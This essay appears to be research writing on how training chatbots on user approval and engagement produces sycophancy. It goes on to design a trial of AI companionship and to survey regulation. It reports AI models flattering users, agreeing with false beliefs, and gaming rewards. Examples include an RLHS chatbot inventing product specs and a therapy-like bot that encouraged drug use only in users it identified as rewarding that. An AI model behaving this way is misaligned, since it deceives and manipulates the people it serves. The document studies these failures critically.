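Approval remains a good guide when *c* is smaller than the variance of B divided by the variance of V. This is likely when users can check a reply themselves, as when a programmer runs the assistant's code, but less likely when someone asks whether to leave her husband.

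Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, so on most questions, training on approval would have made it more truthful. But these were questions of fact, and people may find it harder to reward corrections about their own behaviour.

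A developer can't determine which case applies from the correlation between alliance and outcome in therapy, because that correlation comes from comparing different clients rather than different replies to the same user.

### Engagement training at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research optimized its companion app for engagement. Users of the app talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company's researchers counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing and did not ask for a different version. They trained a reward model to predict this, had the chatbot write four replies to each message, and sent the one with the highest score.

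The best reward models made conversations up to 70% longer than they were without a reward model. A separate 30-day test compared three reward models.

| What the reward model predicted | Rise in conversation length | Rise in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

The reward model that increased conversation length the most increased retention the least, so even two measures of engagement can diverge. Star ratings were less useful for training, perhaps because users gave the top rating 84.3% of the time. Irvine and colleagues write that commercial companies often aim to optimise retention. Their study did not include a measure of wellbeing, so it can't show whether the people who stayed were better or worse off for it. The chatbot was also primitive by current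 standards, and a stronger model could presumably keep people talking more effectively.

Other developers have since trained models on users' reactions in live products. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 method called RLUF, whose reward model predicts whether a user will react positively. The method improved results with live users but also encouraged *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer intended.

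### The GPT-4o update

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case in a major product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

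The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the small model's terms, OpenAI had been penalising V in one part of the reward, and the new signals outweighed the penalty.

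Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after two days of monitoring that included feedback from users. User feedback therefore helped the company notice the problem, although favourable user tests had earlier helped persuade it to release the update. OpenAI has since promised to block releases because of problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good.

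This was the company's early assessment, and it includes no experiment in which OpenAI left out only the thumbs data, so we can't tell how much that data contributed to the problem. But the ratings and usage data from the user test failed to reveal the problem, and they were the main reason OpenAI gave for going ahead.

### Training on simulated users

Researchers can isolate the effect of feedback by training on simulated users, whose wishes they control. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model. In one setting, simulated users told a therapist-like chatbot about urges to do things such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when it supported those urges. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged users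 to act on them, even though it had already had safety training.

The researchers then made only 2% of users reward this kind of reply. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background information, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this.

The remedies the researchers tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples made little difference, even at 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful sometimes helped, but when the researchers tried this with a travel-booking chatbot, it stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, the experiment shows what such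 training can produce, but not how common the problem is in real products.

A later paper, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens when a chatbot can't see what each user wants. It used a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward, which is close to training on felt alliance. The experiments varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0% to 50%. The share is 24.6% in the standard version of this training method.

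They tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Before training, the chatbot sided with about 34% of the posters whom readers had judged to be at fault. That share rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seeking users in training. The chatbot also sided more often with posters judged to be in the right, so training had lowered its standard for siding with any poster, but it could still distinguish the two groups as well as before.

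Asking for honesty barely helped. When posters at fault asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong, its rate of siding with them still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request. A user who wants candor may therefore get flattery because other users wanted it. When the researchers let the chatbot see each user's goal during training, it mostly behaved like the earlier chatbots, flattering the users who wanted flattery.

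The same reward didn't change the chatbot's standard when training included no validation-seeking users. So an emotional reward doesn't always lead to flattery, and the effect depends heavily on who gives the feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters judging replies to their own messages favour agreement more than independent raters do, which would make ordinary users a riskier source of feedback than paid strangers. Zhang and colleagues' main results come from one small model and simulated users. Five of six publicly released models with similar training also sided more than their original versions did with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty, but those models differed from the originals in other ways.

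### What warmth costs in accuracy

Training on user approval may cause problems besides flattery, because training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers, including questions about medicine and conspiracy theories.

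| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

For example, a user might write that he feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. Warm models were more likely to comfort such a user and agree that the Earth is flat. According to the abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise for plain questions was 7.4 points.

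The training process doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies in a cold, concise style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on general knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

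This experiment used no user ratings, so it shows a side effect of warmth rather than of training on approval. The warm style also included validating language, which may account for some of the extra agreement. The trade-off may be avoidable. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but nobody knows yet whether a model trained this way would stay accurate.

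### Users choose the agreeable model

A company that never trained on approval would still have to compete for users. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 American adults each discuss a personal problem with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o from their three-week trial, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

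People who chose the agreeable version were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said its advice was the most objective. Some users evidently want to hear objections, so a company could offer a choice of styles, but most people in this study would not have chosen the less agreeable ones. Each conversation lasted only three turns, and some people might have changed their minds after a month or after acting on the advice.

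Chatbots became warmer between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released in those years and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the replies were, from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (interval 0.69 to 1.21). We would expect this if developers were selecting for user approval, but they may also have made their models friendlier on purpose, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations.

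In the same researchers' month-long trial, warm versions lost most of their lead in engagement. A developer who compared versions after one conversation would therefore have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold.

### Asking for the rating later

One remedy is to wait until users have seen the results of a conversation before asking them to rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with simulated customers who asked a chatbot which product to buy. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customers couldn't. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while customers made worse purchases. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had a resolution none of them had. The average benefit fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy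 nothing.

The researchers then had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, and showed customers the simulation before they gave their ratings. Training on these later ratings improved satisfaction and purchases. In a study, human participants who used the chatbot trained this way also made better choices and were more satisfied.

For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a conversation with an AI after it ends, and again when the extension detects a related event, such as an email confirming a trip. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When they revised their trust in the AI's reply, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. The study is very small, and nobody has trained a model on its data, but it shows that researchers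 can collect delayed ratings in ordinary use.

These methods suit decisions with a visible result, such as buying a television, where the customer can see whether it has the promised resolution. Someone who has confided in an AI for two years has no such result to check, and may not notice when a friendship lapses. The men in the Cambridge-Somerville study were not reliable judges of their counsellors even decades later. Delayed ratings are better than immediate ones, but for long relationships a developer would also need separate measures of outcome.

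### An alliance score as a reward or a marketing claim

A company could try to improve on thumbs-up data by training on the WAI-SR, which at least includes questions about goals and tasks. *CARE* (2026) describes a model that predicts a client's alliance ratings from the text of a counselling session, and the researchers applied it to 2,236 sessions. The company could use such predictions as a reward without asking users to fill in the questionnaire.

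The total alliance score would probably be easiest to raise through the bond items, which new Woebot users already rated well above the task items. Because the total is an average of 12 items, raising the four bond items by 0.9 points each would raise it by 0.3, even if users agreed with the chatbot no more than before on what to work on.

A chatbot risks a lower score when it disagrees with a user. In the *CARE* data, sessions in which clients responded well to a counsellor's challenge had higher predicted alliance, particularly on tasks. So a good challenge can raise the score, as research on repairing ruptures would suggest. But the chatbot would have to judge when a user is ready to be challenged, and agreeing is easier. If failed challenges lower the score more than successful ones raise it, the chatbot will learn to avoid challenging users at all.

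Automatic scoring adds another problem. *Interactive Agents* (2024) compared real counselling sessions with sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. A language model rated the alliance in each.

| Average alliance rating | Real sessions | Simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 5.51 | 6.05 |
| Tasks | 5.70 | 6.19 |
| Bond | 5.81 | 5.95 |

The simulated sessions scored higher on all three parts, even though no real client could benefit from them. The gap was smallest for the bond, so if sessions are scored automatically, a chatbot might raise its score most by talking fluently about goals and tasks.

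The average score can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 500 users rate the alliance at 4.5 and another 500 rate it at 2.5, for an average of 3.5. If 300 of the second group quit, the average of the remaining ratings rises to 3.9, even though nobody's relationship has improved. Training on those ratings would then fit the chatbot more closely to the people who already liked it.

Ratings can be missing for other reasons too. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians played patients in conversations with two versions of an AI. The researchers could compare WAI-SR scores for only 21 of 60 pairs of conversations because the clinicians had marked many items as not applicable to a single interview. The researchers warn that the missing answers could have biased the comparison. A company that advertises an average alliance score should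 therefore report how many people started, how many answered, and what happened to the rest.

Once a company has trained on an alliance score, the score is also much weaker evidence that the product is good. Any correlation between the score and benefit to users came from relationships that nobody had optimised to raise the score, so it may not hold after training. Similarly, a school that drilled its pupils on last year's exam paper couldn't use their marks on that paper to show how much they had learned.

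### When warmth keeps people in treatment

Defenders of warm AI can reply that a treatment can't help people who quit. This argument is serious and fits the evidence from therapy that a good alliance may reduce dropout and help clients get through exposure tasks.

Suppose a course of exercises improves depression by 0.4 SD in people who finish it and does nothing for the rest. If 40% finish with a neutral chatbot, the average improvement is 0.16 SD. If 60% finish with a warm chatbot because of its warmth, the average rises to 0.24 SD, and training for warmth has helped. But suppose the warm chatbot also lets people skip the hardest exercises, so that finishing improves depression by only 0.25 SD. The average is then 0.15 SD, slightly worse than with the neutral chatbot, even though more people finished and users probably liked the warm chatbot better.

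The argument therefore holds only if people are staying in a useful treatment. Chai's reward models brought more people back to the app, but its chatbots offered entertainment and company rather than treatment.

A company could find out which case applies to its product by randomly assigning people to versions trained more or less strongly on user approval. It would need to record which exercises people did and measure outcomes for everyone, including those who quit. If warmth helps by keeping people in treatment, more of them will do the difficult exercises, and average outcomes will improve across everyone assigned to the warm version. If the company is mostly selecting for flattery, ratings and return visits will rise while outcomes stay the same or get worse. A third version, trained to be warm but to disagree when it has reason to, would show whether the benefit requires agreement.

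Companies that already run many retention tests could add a short outcome questionnaire to each test, then plot how much each change to the chatbot affected outcomes against how much it affected approval. The slope of a line fitted to these points would estimate the quantity that equals (1 − 3c)/4 in the small model. A clearly positive slope would justify using approval as a rough guide for similar changes, but companies would have to keep checking the slope, because further training on approval could change it.

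## A trial that could show whether a long-term AI relationship helps

Everyone in a company's retention test uses the product, so even a test with good outcome questionnaires can't show whether people would be better off without it. Researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use the AI, and a trial long enough for friendships to form or lapse. Starting to use an AI and giving one up are different choices, so a full answer takes two trials, one with new users and one with established users.

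### Stating the question exactly

An *estimand* is the exact quantity researchers want to estimate. "Does AI help lonely people?" is too vague to specify one, because the answer depends on which people, compared with what, on which outcome and after how long. Under an international guideline for drug trials, adopted in 2019, researchers should also decide in advance what to do when people stop the treatment or start another.

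| | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Adults who often feel lonely, want to try an AI for company and have never used one regularly | Adults who have talked to an AI for company every week for at least a year |
| What they get | Free access to the AI for nine months | Eight weeks with less AI or none, plus support |
| Compared with | A journalling app | Carrying on as usual, plus the same support |
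| Outcome | Average loneliness | Average loneliness |
| After how long | Nine months | Eight weeks |
| If people don't follow the plan | They stay in their assigned group | They stay in their assigned group |

The trial would recruit lonely people because they have room to improve and companies sell companion apps mainly to them. It would last nine months, three times as long as the longest trial so far, but not several years, because few people would accept restrictions on their social lives for that long.

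Over nine months, some people in the journalling group will download a companion app, and some in the AI group will get bored and stop. If researchers dropped these people from the analysis, they would lose the benefit of random assignment, because those who abandon the AI may be the ones it failed to help. Analysing everyone as part of their assigned group measures the effect of offering the AI, which is the effect a doctor or health service needs to know because they can't make people use it.

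### New users: an AI, a journal or another person

A computer would randomly assign new users to one of three groups. The AI group would get a companion that remembers earlier conversations. The journalling group would get an app with a new writing prompt each day. Participants in the third group would text or call each other in pairs.

The journal is the main comparison because it takes up similar time, is available at any hour and lets people express their troubles. People can also believe that a journal might help them, which is less likely with word games. Researchers would ask all three groups to spend at least ten minutes on three days a week for the first month, and then as much or as little time as they liked, because nine months of compulsory conversation would become a chore. Soon after assignment, people would rate how much they expected to benefit, so that researchers could check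 whether the groups began with similar expectations.

A waiting list would be cheaper. But when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consulted an advisory committee in November 2025 about a hypothetical chatbot for treating depression, the committee felt that waiting lists "may not be ideal controls" (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

The pairs are a much harder test for the AI. Texting a fellow student was the only activity that reduced loneliness in Li and colleagues' two-week trial. Paired participants can also give support as well as receive it. Some pairs won't get on, so people should be able to ask for a new partner. If the AI beat the journal but did worse than the pairs, it would be worth offering mainly to people who can't find or don't want a human partner.

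Researchers would also randomly assign half of the AI group to a warm version and half to a neutral one. The two versions should give the same advice and disagree with users equally often. Researchers would have to check this with test conversations, because a warmer AI may flatter people more.

### Established users: a supported break

Researchers can't make anyone keep up a two-year relationship with an AI for a control group. Few people who rely on one would give it up for a year, but they might agree to eight weeks without it. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI assistants. At that rate, eight weeks would cost $320 a person, though people who love their companion may want more.

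Many would still refuse to stop completely, and those who refuse are probably the most attached. Researchers could therefore ask each person beforehand whether they would agree to stop or only to halve their use. They would then randomly assign people within each group either to make the change they had agreed to or to carry on as usual. They should also report the results for stopping and for cutting down separately, since the people who agree to each are likely to differ.

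People who stop would taper off over the first two weeks, plan what to do at the times they usually talk to the AI, and get a weekly call from a trained supporter. They could restart at any time without losing their pay. People who carry on as usual would need the same weekly calls, because otherwise a difference between the groups could be due to the calls rather than to stopping.

Both groups should earn the same for answering questionnaires and following their instructions. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, participants asked to abstain could earn $80 for doing so for two weeks, but the control group could earn a bonus of only $5.71, and more of its participants dropped out. The trial's browser extension worked only in Chrome and detected messages from other devices only on ChatGPT. A trial of companion users would mostly need similar software on their phones, and would need participants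 to say honestly whether they had switched to another app.

Eight weeks should be enough for the first distress to pass, but not for someone to rebuild a neglected friendship, so researchers should follow people for the rest of the year after they get the AI back. Follow-up can also show effects that appear only after the break ends. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had abstained felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group did (both by 0.18 SD), but only at the follow-up two weeks after the break.

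Even with this follow-up, the established-user trial can't show whether people's past years with the AI did them good.

### Other ways to use random assignment

Some people won't let a computer decide whether they use an AI. In an *encouragement design*, researchers randomly choose who gets a nudge, such as a free upgrade or a reminder to take a break, and everyone then does as they like. Suppose 50% of people with a free upgrade talk to a companion every day, compared with 20% of people without it, and the people with the upgrade end up 0.03 SD less lonely on average. The upgrade changed the habits of only 30% of people, so the estimated effect on them is

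0.03 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.10 SD

This is the effect on people who talk to the AI daily *because of* the upgrade, not on devoted users who would have done so anyway. The calculation also assumes that the upgrade affects loneliness only by changing daily use. That would be false if the upgrade also improved the conversations of people who already talked to the AI every day. Because the upgrade changes so few people's habits, the trial would need about 18,000 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.03 SD. A trial that large is feasible only with a company's help.

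With *staggered access*, everyone eventually gets the AI, but a computer decides when. One group might start in January, another in April and another in July. In June, researchers could compare people who had used the AI for five months, for two months, or not at all. According to the FDA's minutes, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the clinical psychologist Patricia Arean described a version of this design to the agency's committee. The design suits a company that is releasing a new feature gradually anyway. But once the last group starts, everyone has the AI, so the design can't compare a whole year's access with none. Until they start, the later groups are also on a waiting list, with all its drawbacks.

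Companies can most easily randomise a single feature, such as memory or warmth, as Fang and colleagues did with voice. This shows how the feature affects people who use the product, but it doesn't measure the effect of using the product at all.

### What to measure, and when

Researchers would name the eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale in advance as the main outcome for both trials. They would send it to participants outside the app and tell them that the company would never see their answers.

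Measuring loneliness alone isn't enough, since an AI could make people feel less lonely while they see fewer friends. At the FDA's meeting, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker described patients whose attachment to an AI had undermined their plans to see more people. A claim of benefit should therefore require both less loneliness and no meaningful loss of time with others. Participants would record that time in a diary for one week every three months. Using a phone to count calls and messages would take less effort, but it would leave out time spent in person, such as dinner with friends.

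Two more ratings would come from people other than the participant. Each participant would name a friend or relative who could report how often they meet and how the participant seems. An interviewer who doesn't know which group the participant is in would ask about their social life over the past month and rate it. Participants might reveal that they have an AI, so interviewers should guess the group after each interview. With three groups, they should be right only about a third of the time if they don't know the group. Participants with nobody to name are too important to leave out, so they would have only the interview rating.

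Participants in the AI group would rate their felt alliance with the AI every month, as a measure of process only. No rating of the AI would count towards a finding that it helps. Researchers would separately measure dependence and whether people still enjoy the AI.

The trial should measure use from the company's logs instead of people's memories. Two weeks after the break in Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had abstained reported spending less time on AI than the control group did (by 0.43 SD), but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference.

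| Time | New users | Established users |
|---|---|---|
| Before assignment | All outcomes, diary, friend's report, interview, expectations of AI | All outcomes, diary, friend's report, interview, felt alliance, dependence |
| Every two weeks | Harm questions and three loneliness items | The same, but weekly during the break |
| Every month | Felt alliance, enjoyment and dependence (AI group) | Enjoyment and dependence, for anyone using an AI |
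| Month 2 | – | **Main result**, with interview and friend's report; the break ends |
| Months 3 and 6 | All outcomes and diary | All outcomes and diary |
| Month 9 | **Main result**, with interview and friend's report; half of the AI group then lose free access | All outcomes and diary |
| Month 10 | Distress after losing access | – |
| Month 12 | All outcomes, diary, interview, friend's report | All outcomes, diary, interview, friend's report |

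At month 9, a computer would randomly choose half of the AI group to lose free access after a month's warning. Three months later, researchers could compare them with the half who kept it. If the people who lost the AI were lonelier, they had been getting something from the relationship that they couldn't quickly replace, though part of the difference might be grief. If they were no lonelier and saw more people, that would be evidence that the AI had been displacing time with others. Some would pay to keep their companion, but researchers would still count them in the group assigned to lose free access.

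### How many people

For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting 0.1 SD therefore takes 1,600 people in each group. If 20% drop out, researchers have to recruit 1,600 ÷ 0.8 = 2,000.

People's loneliness at the start of the trial predicts much of the variation in their loneliness later. If the two scores correlate at *r*, adjusting for the starting score multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier is 0.51, so a trial that would have needed 2,000 participants needs 1,020.

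| Effect to detect | Needed at the end, per group | Recruited, with 20% dropout | Recruited, if also adjusting for the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,400 | 8,000 | 4,080 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,020 |
| 0.2 SD | 400 | 500 | 255 |
| 0.3 SD | 178 | 222 | 113 |

With 1,020 people in each group, the new-user trial would need 3,060 people and the established-user trial 2,040. The total of 5,100 is large but realistic, since Kirk and colleagues recruited 3,534 for their two studies. The human pairs would need a few more people, because two people who talk every week tend to have good and bad months together.

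Both assumptions behind the figure of 1,020 could be wrong. Over nine months, the correlation might be only 0.5, which would raise the figure to 1,500. Dropout could also exceed 20%. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of participants in four weeks, and the year-long Character.AI study lost 63%. Researchers should collect several contact details for each person, pay more for the later questionnaires, and phone anyone who stops answering. Long-term follow-up is possible, since McCord located 98% of the Cambridge-Somerville men after 30 years.

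Recruiting established users may be the hardest part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants. At the same rate, finding 2,040 would mean screening about 26,000, and fewer people use an AI for company than for work.

### How small an effect is worth finding

In Fang and colleagues' trial, the eight-item loneliness scale ran from 1 to 4, and scores had an SD of 0.77. An effect of 0.1 SD would be about 0.08 points, equivalent to six in ten people moving one step on one of the eight items, which few of them would notice. But the average would be the same if a quarter of users improved by 0.4 SD and the rest didn't change, which would matter for a product with millions of users.

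The threshold should also depend on how much time and money the relationship takes. Fifteen minutes a day is about 91 hours a year, and a person could do a lot about loneliness in that time. Comparing the AI with an equally long activity partly accounts for this. A health service that has to pay for the AI might reasonably set the threshold at 0.2 SD. For a cheap product that people choose themselves, 0.1 SD seems fair for both benefit and harm, but researchers should first ask lonely people how much change would be worthwhile to them.

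A trial that finds no significant harm hasn't shown that the AI is harmless, because a small trial will rarely find anything. To rule out meaningful harm, researchers have to set a limit in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of it. With 816 people left in each group, the 95% interval would extend about 0.07 SD either side of the estimate. Here are four possible results, with positive numbers meaning less loneliness in the AI group:

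| Estimate | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +0.12 SD | +0.05 to +0.19 | The AI helps, though perhaps by less than 0.1 SD |
| +0.02 SD | −0.05 to +0.09 | No meaningful benefit or harm on average |
| −0.04 SD | −0.11 to +0.03 | Can't rule out meaningful harm |
| −0.12 SD | −0.19 to −0.05 | The AI harms, though perhaps by less than 0.1 SD |

If the AI made no difference, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a harm of 0.1 SD. Researchers should apply the same test to time spent with other people.

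Averages can also hide a minority who get much worse. If 6% of the journalling group got reliably worse, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a higher rate in the AI group only if that rate was nearly 10% or more. Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes are too rare for any trial of this size to compare properly.

### Keeping participants safe

A board of clinicians and statisticians with no ties to the company would compare the groups every three months. Three comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would carry about an 11% chance of a false alarm, while a 1% threshold keeps that chance below 3%. At that threshold, if 60 of 1,000 people in the journalling group were reliably worse, 91 of 1,000 in the AI group would be enough to pause the trial. A single death or psychotic episode that the AI may have encouraged should lead to an immediate review, whatever the statistics.

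The board should not treat early signs that the AI is helping as a reason to stop the trial. Early gains are common, and the purpose of the trial is to find out whether they last.

Individual participants need protection sooner than groups do. If someone's depression score gets reliably worse or they report suicidal thoughts, a clinician should call them the same day, so researchers should send questions about depression and suicidal thoughts only when a clinician is on duty. Software that scans conversations can add to the questionnaires but not replace them. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes tests in which language models recognised explicit statements of suicidal intent but were unreliable with vaguer ones. One model treated a remark about having wondered about death lately as a philosophical question.

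Clinicians should respond to alerts in the same way in every group. Even so, their calls may prevent some of the harm the AI would otherwise do, so the trial could make the AI look safer than it is for people who use it without monitoring.

People in immediate danger of suicide, or with current psychosis or mania, should not take part. But every exclusion limits what the trial can show, and the FDA's committee wanted as few as possible. Someone with a history of depression is a typical companion user and should be able to join. Researchers would have to study the excluded people and anyone under 18 separately, in smaller numbers and with closer supervision.

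### Updates, data and independence

The company will probably change its model during the nine months. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's committee that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. Researchers could ask the company to keep one version running for the whole trial, but by the end they would have tested a product that few people still use.

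It seems better to let the company update the AI during the trial, because companions in ordinary use keep changing too. Researchers would record every version and run the same test conversations with each one to see whether its warmth, accuracy or readiness to disagree had changed. The company could also release major updates to a random half of the AI group a month early, so that researchers could measure the effect of each update. If a later model behaves very differently in the test conversations, the trial's result may not apply to it.

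The trial depends on the company for its logs and for control over who has access to the AI, so the contract should bar the company from using the data to train its models and give it no power to delay publication. Participants should decide whether researchers may read their conversations, and be able to take part even if they refuse. Independent researchers should hold the outcome data and do the analysis. Before recruiting anyone, they should publish the estimands, the limit for harm, the stopping rules and their plan for missing answers.

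### Reading the results

Felt alliance is useful for comparing the warm and neutral versions of the AI, but it can't help interpret the main comparison because people can't form an alliance with a journal.

| | Outcome better with the warm version | Outcome no better with the warm version |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt alliance higher** | Keep the warm version, provided dependence and harm haven't risen. The stronger relationship may be part of the reason. | Don't advertise the alliance score as a benefit. Choose the neutral version if dependence has risen, and otherwise let users decide. |
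| **Felt alliance no higher** | Keep the warm version, and look for another reason why it helps, such as people doing more of what it suggests. | The warmth made no difference that matters. Change something else. |

If the outcome is worse with the warm version, the company should withdraw it, however much people like it.

"No better" has to mean that the interval rules out a worthwhile benefit. With only half of the AI group on each version, the interval would extend about 0.1 SD on either side of the estimate, so this comparison would often be inconclusive. A company could repeat it cheaply with many more users, because both versions already exist and nobody has to go without the AI.

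Even the top left result wouldn't prove that the alliance caused the benefit, because the warm version might just be easier to follow. Nicholas Jacobson, who helped to develop Therabot, told the FDA's committee that people can be expected to bond with mental health tools, and that good design should direct this bond towards treatment rather than companionship. If he is right, felt alliance should predict improvement mainly among people who act on what the AI suggests. Researchers could make a first check of this using the trial's monthly ratings and diaries.

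### What regulators ask for

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. The FDA's advisory committee had asked for much of what a trial like this would provide: active comparisons, outcomes that include how well people function, counts of the safety events that a chatbot misses, and good trials by independent investigators over a substantial time. It also noted that the relationship between engagement and clinical outcomes may not be well understood. But the committee only advises the FDA, and its meeting covered products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness, not apps that offer only company or general-purpose assistants.

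In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on its page for the paper that the document sets no expectations about evidence. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the evidence the agency asks for could depend on a device's risk, and that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency is considering an approach loosely modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. An exam of this kind could show that a chatbot gives competent replies, but not whether users are less lonely after nine months of talking to it.

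Companion apps fall mainly under state law. By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four common themes: telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and restricting claims to be a mental health professional. A company could do all four without finding out whether its users are better off.

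California requires more data than most. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). That number is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the software gets better at detecting distress, or if the app gains users. It also includes no comparison with people who don't use the app.

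A second California law, signed in September 2026, deals more directly with harm. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies whose companion chatbots are open to children will have to assess the risk of severe psychological harm, among other harms, before releasing a new or substantially changed version. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters (2026), the assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm, and independent auditors will check that companies comply. The digest mentions no requirement for a control group. An earlier version of the bill would have required the state's attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits. Under the final law, the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so outside researchers may learn little from the audits.
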